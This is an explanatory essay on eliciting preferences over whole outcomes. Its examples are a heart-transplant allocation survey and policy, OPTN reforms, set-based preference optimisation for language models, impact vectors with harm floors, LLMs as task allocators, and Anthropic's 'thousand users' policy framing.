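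Linear utilities make this possible. Suppose instead that a person approves of a policy only if it does well on all three results in at least one of certain sets. There are 20 ways to choose three results from six, and we can't infer from the person's approval of one set whether they approve of another. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten results from twenty. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed to find the best option for two people with arbitrary tastes can grow exponentially with the number of results, even if both people always welcome an improvement.

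The theorem justifies assuming some restriction on people's tastes, but not necessarily a linear formula. Twenty sets are few enough to ask about, and many formulas are more flexible than a linear one without being arbitrary. For example, the power mean that Pardeshi and colleagues studied adds only one number to the weights and can express special concern for the worst result.

### Twenty-six respondents

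The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. Fourteen had a doctorate, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after 8.3 questions on average. We don't know whether they were bored, confused or, like Amsterdam's Participation Council, unwilling to make such trade-offs.

Those who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more random questions, which the researchers used to test the weights. The formula predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% without the 12 questions that participants called too close.

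The search was meant to find each person's weights to within 0.05, which would predict nearly every answer from someone who had linear preferences and never made mistakes. But about a fifth of the clear answers contradicted the formula. Either participants were inconsistent or their preferences were not linear, and asking some questions twice would have helped to tell which. Zilberstein and colleagues also report 91.2% accuracy if they count a wrong prediction as correct when the two scores differ by no more than 0.1. This allowance is generous, because the two options in the sample question differ by only 0.08 under the average weights, so either answer would count as correct.

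They also tested whether language models could find something the formula missed. Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their choices in words. Three models read these participants' answers and explanations and predicted their replies to the test questions.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear formula | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the formula's prediction | 72.3% to 79.2% |
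| Formula for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The formula beat the best language model by four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small. The models added nothing in this test, but that is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear, because a model can also fail to use an explanation. Zilberstein and colleagues did not report how well a simpler formula, such as one with equal weights for everybody, would have done.

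The table shows the average weights and how much they varied between people.

| Result | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged people | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Miles travelled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

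With only 26 people, the order of the top two may be due to chance.

### What the weights imply for single patients

A weight measures how much a person values moving a result from the bottom of its scale to the top. We can work out what it means for one patient by dividing by the number of patients involved. The screen implies about 3,500 hearts a year, so one extra life year for one patient adds 0.37 / 17 / 3,500, or about 0.0000062, to the score. It also implies 1,000 patients from disadvantaged communities, so one more transplant for them raises their rate by 0.1 percentage points and adds 0.09 / 60 × 0.1 = 0.00015, about the same as 24 extra life years.

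| Change | Equivalent in life years under the average weights |
|---|---|
| One more transplant for someone from a disadvantaged community | 24 |
| One fewer death on the waiting list, as counted on the screen | 18 |
| One more transplant for a biologically disadvantaged patient | 11 |
| One more transplant within a year of listing | 6 |
| One heart travelling 540 fewer miles | 1 |

The weight of 0.09 for disadvantaged communities would put a patient who comes from such a community and gains one year ahead of another patient who gains 24, even though the weight looks small. Few participants would probably agree with that ranking if they saw the two patients side by side. They may have reacted to the percentages, which make a 5-point change look modest, and overlooked that the change involved only about 55 people.

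Zilberstein and colleagues show that people can answer questions about results and that a formula predicts most of the answers. Their study cannot show whether these questions capture people's values better than questions about individual patients, because they did not ask the same participants about individual patients. A direct test would ask each participant both kinds of question, then show them any contradictions and ask which answer they stand by.

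The table is possible because the final objective is almost a sum over patients. Five of the six results are averages or shares of a fixed number of hearts or patients. The sixth, survival on the waiting list, is not, because the policy affects how many people go without a transplant. The equity results also measure a disadvantaged group's own transplant rate, not the gap between that group and others. In this study, asking about whole outcomes therefore mainly spared people from forecasting, and could not capture the kind of preference that separated the 20/20 office from the 38/2 one.

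### From weights to a policy

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and used them to train an allocation policy. They adapted a method from *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), which found that simple linear scores for patients could not capture the complexity of heart allocation.

1. They took the real patients and donors from January to March 2019. With full knowledge of who would arrive later, a computer found the allocation with the highest score.
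2. They trained a neural network to imitate those choices without knowing the future. When a heart arrives, each compatible patient gets a number equal to their predicted gain in life years plus a correction from the network, which accounts for the other five results. The patient with the highest number gets the heart.
3. They simulated the policy on the patients and donors who arrived from April to December 2019.

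They compared it with the current US rule, with a greedy rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and with the best possible allocation in hindsight.

| Result | Current rule | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
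| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged people | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Score as a share of the best in hindsight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The optimised policy more than doubles the life years gained per heart compared with the current rule, and raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by 7.4 points. The other rates improve slightly. Hearts travel 20% further, but this barely lowers the policy's score because participants gave distance a weight of only 0.04. Survival on the waiting list, participants' second priority, hardly differs between the four policies.

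### How much the ratios prove

The figures of 0.66 and 0.95 depend on where each scale starts, which can change without any change in people's preferences. All four policies get about 0.21 for waiting-list survival because they are far above 50%, where its scale starts. If the scale started at 80% and each percentage point kept its value, every policy would lose 0.168, and the ratios would be 0.47 for the current rule, 0.88 for the greedy rule and 0.92 for the optimised policy. If the scale started at 0%, they would be 0.79, 0.95 and 0.97.

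Measuring the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves avoids this problem. The current rule scores 0.308 and the best allocation 0.466, so the possible improvement is 0.158. The greedy rule achieves 77% of it and the optimised policy 84%. The greedy rule can do this well without a survey because about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current rule comes from life years.

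The researchers also measured success with the score they had optimised. If the formula misrepresents people's preferences, a policy can score well without being what they want. The researchers could have checked for this by showing participants the columns of results, without labels, and asking which they preferred.

Participants would probably have chosen the optimised policy over the current rule, since it is better on everything except distance. Even someone who cared only about life years and distance would need to weight distance about 2.7 times as heavily to prefer the current rule. The small sample, the missing 22 people and the averaging therefore make little difference to that comparison, which depends much more on the simulation. The life years are predictions from statistical models, and the greedy and optimised policies are scored on the same predictions they use to choose patients.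 They will tend to pick patients whose gains the models overestimate, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

The survey matters more for the choice between the optimised policy and the greedy one. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised policy yields 0.11 fewer life years per heart, but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points for disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for biologically disadvantaged people. Biologically disadvantaged people are worse off under the greedy policy than under the current one. Most people who care about equity at all would accept this trade-off, but they might disagree about how many more life years to give up for equity.

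The average hides such disagreements. The standard deviation of the weight given to biologically disadvantaged people is larger than the mean, so a few participants must have given them far more weight than the rest did. Averaging the weights maximises the sum of the participants' utilities, which is a defensible way to combine them, but Zilberstein and colleagues accept that other ways may be fairer to minorities or harder to manipulate.

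Fixed weights also don't let participants set a minimum acceptable level for an outcome. Under the average weights, one more life year per heart makes up for a fall of about 15 percentage points in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities, whether the rate falls from 60% to 45% or from 35% to 20%. A participant who would accept the first fall but not the second can't express this through the weights. Participants also can't express a concern that grows as a gap widens. If everyone else's transplant rate rose by 20 points and the disadvantaged rate stayed the same, the change would count only as an improvement in the score.

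If people do have such preferences, it matters which options the researchers showed them. The options in the first phase cluster around the current estimate of a person's weights. For someone with average weights, they centre on about 18 life years per heart and a transplant rate of about 31% for disadvantaged communities, whereas the optimised policy achieves 10 years and 66%. The researchers chose hypothetical options so that the weights would remain useful as medicine and donor supply change. This works if preferences are linear, but if they aren't, the weights describe what people want in situations that no policy is likely to produce.

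### The paused reform

Under the current rule, doctors place adults in one of six urgency statuses. The rule combines status with blood type and distance to form 68 tiers, and ranks patients within each tier by waiting time. OPTN had planned to replace the tiers with a composite score like the one for lungs, an approach it calls continuous distribution. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports that OPTN ran a weighting exercise for hearts from January to March 2024. On 1 July 2025, the heart committee was preparing questions for a simulation of the results, according to OPTN (2025).

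That month the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, stopped the work. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that OPTN first had to deal with allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next person on the ranked list. The heart committee objected. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record members' concerns that heart patients are more likely to die waiting than other transplant candidates, and that years of work would be wasted. In September the chair expected the pause to last up to about a year, according to OPTN (2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review*, which was online in June 2026, says the pause will last until OPTN has corrected the problem.

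The committee has meanwhile begun looking at exceptions, which let a hospital list a patient at a higher status than the standard criteria allow. According to the July minutes, exceptions accounted for more than 60% of adult status 1 assignments and more than half of adult status 2 assignments. Hospitals would make similar requests under any new policy, so its real results could differ from the simulated ones.

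Lung allocation shows that officials can change weights without deciding what they want to achieve. In November 2025 OPTN's board raised the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15% and shrank the others in proportion. It hoped that shorter distances would lead organ procurement organisations, which offer donated organs to patients, to follow the list. Distance now counts about 59% more relative to everything else. The change took effect in May 2026 and will expire after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, quotes minutes in which the lung committee "voted unanimously" against changing the points.

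In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, patients and relatives warned that early modelling had predicted more deaths among high-risk patients. One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, accepted that deaths might rise for a while, but thought the change could discourage hospitals from keeping patients on the list until they were extremely ill. A survey about results could ask the public how many extra deaths they would accept for a more orderly system, but it could not settle the dispute over the new weights' effects.

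The six results in the heart study would not cover this dispute either, because none of them measures whether organ procurement organisations follow the ranking. Zilberstein and colleagues' policy sends hearts 20% further than the current rule. The board has moved lung allocation towards shorter distances because it thinks long distances lead these organisations to skip patients on the list. If the board is right and the same applies to hearts, some patients whom the optimised policy ranks first would never be offered the heart.

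## Judging sets of answers from language models

The heart study reduced a whole allocation policy to six results. A language model also follows a policy, which covers every possible prompt, but developers usually learn what people want from it by asking them to compare two answers at a time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give an example of what this misses. If someone asks an image generator for a software engineer, a picture of a man is no better or worse than a picture of a woman, but people can still prefer a generator that draws some of each to one that draws only men. Similarly, 7 is as good a random digit as any other, but a chatbot that nearly always answers 7 is not choosing at random.

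### Comparing sets of answers

Wang and colleagues adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much training has changed its probability:

score of an answer = β × log(its probability now / its probability before training)

The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The scores replace rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, so training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

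In the new version, each comparison is between two sets of answers to the same prompt, and a set's score is the average of its members' scores. An average is the natural choice because the model draws each answer independently. The probability of a set is therefore the product of its members' probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Dividing this sum by the number of answers stops larger sets from counting more.

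Wang and colleagues also adapt identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected scores and penalises the squared distance from it. Their version uses average scores over all the answers a model might give, but training can sample only a few, which inflates the penalty on average. Suppose the preferred answers average 2, the rejected ones average 1, and the target gap is 1. The true penalty is (2 − 1 − 1)² = 0. But if individual scores have a variance of 4 in both sets, drawing one answer from each gives an average penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, and drawing five from each gives 1.6. They correct this by estimating the variance from the sampled answers and subtracting its contribution, which requires at least two answers per set. They found no equally simple correction for DPO, but its error shrinks as the sets grow.

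The excess penalty can also distort training. A model can reduce it by making the scores more alike, which means changing every answer's probability in the same proportion. But a model that overuses 7 has to lower that number's probability and raise the others, which makes the scores less alike. This may help explain why comparing sets improved IPO more than DPO in the first experiment. After training on about 3,000 pairs of sets, the set-based version of IPO chose random numbers more evenly than ordinary IPO for 95 of 100 prompts, and the set-based version of DPO chose them more evenly than ordinary DPO for 80%.

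For the image experiment, the researchers used 40 occupations for training and tested the generator on 10 others. Each preferred set had six pictures, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the rejected pictures came from the original generator. The table gives the Simpson index, the chance that two pictures drawn at random belong to different categories. The middle column gives the gender split that would produce each gender index.

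| Generator | Gender index | Equivalent gender split | Race index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 94 to 6 | 0.124 |
| Trained to imitate the balanced pictures | 0.318 | 80 to 20 | 0.454 |
| DPO with single pictures | 0.283 | 83 to 17 | 0.447 |
| DPO with sets of six | 0.353 | 77 to 23 | 0.516 |
| Perfect balance | 0.5 | 50 to 50 | 0.667 |

Comparing sets worked best, but simply imitating the balanced pictures achieved about 85% of the same improvement without any comparisons.

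Using sets also made the fiction more varied. The researchers measured how far the mix of genres was from an even spread, where 0 is perfectly even. Ordinary DPO scored 0.170, compared with 0.126 for sets of three stories and 0.142 for sets of five. Ordinary IPO scored 0.125, compared with 0.094 for sets of three and 0.050 for sets of five.

In a further experiment, sets helped because averaging reduced labelling mistakes, not because of variety. The researchers labelled every answer from a large model as better than every answer from a smaller one, which is true on average but often wrong for a particular pair. If the large model's answer is better in 60% of single comparisons and quality follows a bell curve, the average quality of five of its answers is higher than that of five from the smaller model in about 71% of comparisons. When GPT-4o judged each comparison instead, sets had no clear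 advantage.

The researchers assumed that equal proportions were best for digits, genders, races and genres, without asking people which mix they wanted. That assumption is uncontroversial for digits, but some people may want pictures of an occupation to reflect the mix of people who do it. A survey could show respondents several sets of pictures and ask which set they prefer.

Even with such answers, the training method could not fully represent a preference for balance. A set's score is the average of its pictures' separate scores, so an even set cannot outscore both an all-male and an all-female one, just as no fixed penalties put the 20/20 office ahead of both lopsided ones. Comparing even sets with equal numbers of all-male and all-female ones would leave the scores equal and the generator's original bias intact. The experiment avoided this because the original generator's pictures were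 lopsided, so the comparisons for each occupation mostly pushed in one direction. But nothing in the comparisons would stop the training at an even split.

With independent draws, a perfectly balanced generator produces exactly three men and three women in only 31% of sets of six. Someone who wants every set to be evenly split therefore needs more than a balanced generator, just as someone who wants the screening office to be fair every year needs more than a fair long-run average.

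### When a preference over models reduces to single answers

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove exactly when separate scores are enough. They treat a model as a rule that gives each possible response to each prompt a probability, and consider a developer who ranks whole models. Their theorem uses four conditions:

- completeness, which means that the developer can compare any two models;
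- transitivity, which means that a developer who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R;
- continuity, which means that if Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q;
- independence, which means that a developer who prefers P to Q also prefers a mixture of P and R to the same mixture of Q and R.

The ranking meets all four conditions if and only if the developer could produce it by giving every response to every prompt a fixed score and adding up the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum adapt the proof from decision theory, where a gamble's prize depends on the state of the world, by treating prompts as states and responses as prizes.

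A preference for balance satisfies the first three conditions but violates independence. Suppose a developer prefers a generator that draws men and women equally often over one that draws only men.

1. Mix each of them half and half with a generator that draws only women.
2. The balanced generator becomes one that draws 25% men and 75% women.
3. The all-male generator becomes one that draws 50% of each.
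4. Independence therefore requires the developer to prefer 25/75 to 50/50, which is the opposite of what someone who wants balance would choose.

Whitfill and Slocum assume independence without defending it. The usual defence in decision theory is that only one outcome of a gamble happens, so the outcomes that might have happened instead should not affect the value of the one that does. Diamond's coin example already casts doubt on this for a single toss. The defence is even weaker for a language model, because all the outcomes happen, to different users. If 10,000 people ask for a picture of a software engineer, each of them receives one.

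It also matters which answers the set includes. An image generator that draws only male engineers and only female nurses may draw equal numbers of men and women overall, even though its pictures for each prompt are all of one sex. Wang and colleagues compare sets of answers to a single prompt, and contrast this with work by Melnyk and others that optimises the answers to all prompts jointly. As in the hiring experiments, anyone who asks people about balance has to decide which set they should judge it over.

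Whitfill and Slocum focus mainly on a different gap in the usual data, which is that ordinal feedback records which answer is better but not by how much. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers, the second wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method can always find the developer's favourite model from ordinal feedback alone, because two developers can agree on every pair of answers and still disagree about which prompts matter most.

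Their solution is cardinal feedback, which also records how strong each preference is. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The payments were hypothetical, and in a separate check the labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

One of their experiments also included a small outcome-level question, in which labellers compared pairs of whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated payments favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. Where the two methods disagreed, training on payments matched the labellers' preference in 44 of 48 cases. Adding up judgments of single prompts therefore worked well here, but people have little reason to care about the mix of answers across only three prompts.

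Cardinal feedback can't reveal a wish for balance either. Someone who thinks the two pictures of an engineer are equally good would pay nothing to swap one for the other, unless the question showed a tally of what the generator had drawn for other people.

### Impact vectors and limits on harm

So far the distribution has been over a model's answers. A developer may also care how the benefits of those answers are distributed across people who want different things. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate this. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as detail and formality, and assume that everyone's utility is linear in those features. For every question, the model chooses between two answers. Its impact vector has one number for each feature:

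impact = average over all questions of (first answer's feature − second answer's feature) × (chance of choosing the first answer − ½)

A person's welfare is the sum of the impact numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for everybody, even if they differ internally. A welfare of 0 means that the model is no better for that person than choosing by coin toss.

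Suppose each question offers a choice between two answers that differ by one unit, in detail for half of the questions and in formality for the other half. Ana's weights are 4 for detail and 2 for formality, and Ben's are −3 and 1.

| Rule for the model | Chance of the more detailed answer | Chance of the more formal answer | Impact on detail and formality | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
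|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the total | 100% | 100% | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Maximise the total with nobody below 0 | 67% | 100% | 0.08 and 0.25 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Follow a randomly chosen person on each question | 50% | 100% | 0 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Make the worse-off person as well off as possible | 43% | 100% | −0.04 and 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

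The third rule sets a harm floor, a level below which nobody's welfare may fall. Because welfare is linear in the impact vector, a floor cuts off part of the range of possible impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best remaining model also maximises an ordinary weighted total in which the people at their floor get extra weight. In the example, Ben's weight rises from 1 to 1.33 while Ana's stays at 1. A developer can use the new weights as a training target. The same method works for a group if the developer uses its average preference, although some members can be badly off even when the average is acceptable.

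The weights alone don't always determine the answer. With weights of 1 and 1.33, Ana's wish for detail and Ben's dislike of it cancel out, so the last three rows of the table tie. The developer also needs the floor to know that the model should give the more detailed answer 67% of the time. With many kinds of question, such ties would usually affect only a few. The result is compatible with the limits of scalar rewards because the weights only have to make the chosen policy one of the best, not rank every policy correctly.

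Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons resembles the fourth rule. If the training questions are typical of those the model will face, the trained model has the same impact as one that answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would. When people always choose the answer they prefer and everyone has the same chance of being drawn, the rule is a random dictatorship, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the rule that maximises the total, by contrast, Ben could exaggerate his dislike of detail from −3 to −5 and make the model always give the less detailed answer. But a random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it can do great harm to a minority with an intense preference.

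The researchers estimated people's weights from four existing sets of pairwise choices about kidney allocation, deliveries by a food charity, whom a self-driving car should spare, and chatbot answers. The table shows how much of the highest possible total a random dictatorship would lose in each set.

| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Share of the highest total lost |
|---|---|---|
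| Kidneys | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food deliveries | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Self-driving cars | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about which features were good.

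The researchers tested harm floors on the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people in five countries. The table does not show how much these floors reduce average welfare. Some people were worse off than under a coin toss when the model maximised total welfare, learned from pooled comparisons or followed a random dictatorship. The floors kept everyone from falling below the chosen level, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of this reduction, and everyone else would have gained if one of them had left the group.

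These results depend on the linear formula. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked it by adding squared features, so that an extra unit of something could matter more or less as its amount increased. Adding them raised the accuracy of predicted kidney choices from 87.8% to 89.1%. Accuracy could not go much higher, because people gave a different answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question again. The richer formula made predictions worse for food deliveries and self-driving cars, and gave mixed results for chatbot answers.

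Adding features to single answers cannot capture a preference for a balanced mix of genders across pictures, because someone with that preference does not care which gender any one picture shows. Impact vectors can represent concern about how welfare is distributed across people, but they treat each person's welfare as a sum over answers.

The planner also sets the floors, and no one asked people how high they should be. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest using each person's welfare under a coin toss or a random dictatorship, a maximum loss relative to each person's best case, or the highest floor that everyone can reach. They acknowledge that this gives power to whoever chooses, and leave open who that should be. Researchers could show people a table like Ana and Ben's and ask which row they prefer, or try to infer the floors from past decisions, as Pardeshi and colleagues do for welfare functions.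 Respondents would need to judge the rows as observers or from behind a veil of ignorance, since Ana has a reason to choose the second row and Ben the last.

### Language models as allocators

A language model may itself have to choose how to distribute something. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models do this. Each model assigned questions about facts and mathematics to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The questions came in 63 series of 50, and a model could reassign a question if the first recipient failed.

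Shi and colleagues treated each task as a job opportunity that benefits whoever receives it. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers relative to their cost, which depended on length. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If some of the 12 recipients split all the tasks equally and the rest get none, the fairness score is the fraction of recipients who get tasks, so it is 0.5 when six do. The combined score multiplies fairness by efficiency, so a very low score on either lowers it.

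| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule that picks from the recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

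All 20 models distributed the tasks less equally but more efficiently than random choice did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning, putting total output ahead of equality. But a committed utilitarian should have produced much more. The most efficient model scored 69.46, just over half the score of the simple rule that pursued returns. Random choice had a higher combined score than 15 of the models.

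Much of the inequality may therefore reflect poor judgment about the recipients rather than a preference for output. At the start, each model saw a public rating of every recipient's general ability. Models near the top of a popular chatbot ranking tended to keep relying on these ratings, even when the recipients' results were mediocre. Limited memory may also have mattered, because the models saw only the three latest turns, while the simple rules used running totals.

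The models' choices also changed with the instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their fairness by 0.08 on average and cut their efficiency by about 6 points. A preference that shifts this easily is a poor predictor of how a model would distribute real benefits. Nobody stood to gain or lose in the experiment, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

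A rater who judged the models' decisions one at a time might approve of them all, because the inequality appears only when someone counts who received the 50 tasks. But the combined score has its own bias, because the researchers chose to multiply the two measures, and a different formula could give the top score to the rule aimed at returns.

### One reply to a thousand people

Developers can also ask a model to consider the whole group of people its reply might reach. Anthropic gives this advice to its language model, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In the online edition, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and says that it shapes the model's behaviour through training, although the model may not always live up to it.

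Under this advice, Claude should first imagine that 1,000 users have sent the same message asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or concerned about safety. The information is useful and easy to find, so Claude should probably explain which chemicals to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

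Claude usually can't verify what users say about their intentions, so it can't answer curious and dangerous users differently if their messages and context are the same. Anthropic therefore concludes that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests are so risky that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Claude can grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to the remaining users is large.

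Suppose 999 of the 1,000 senders would each gain 1 unit from an answer and the last would use it to cause 500 units of harm. Answering would be 499 units better than refusing. If the harm were 5,000 units, refusing would be better. A rater who pictured only a typical sender would approve of answering in both cases.

This comparison is still additive. It sums the benefits and harms across senders, and thinking about policies changes who is included in the sum. Other parts of the advice involve effects that depend on several replies together. Anthropic notes that thinking in policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It also wants Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could make opinions more alike across society. Influencing one user slightly may be harmless, but the same influence in millions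 of conversations could weaken public debate. A fixed penalty per conversation would understate this harm if the harm grows faster than the number of people affected.

In this exercise, Claude has to guess who is writing and what they would do with the answer, then choose the best way to respond to all of them. For the question about chemicals, one careful answer can suit nearly everyone. But if 1,000 people ask for a story about a software engineer, sending them all the same story would give every reader an engineer of the same gender, however good the story was. The best policy may be to send a mix of stories, none of which is better than the others.
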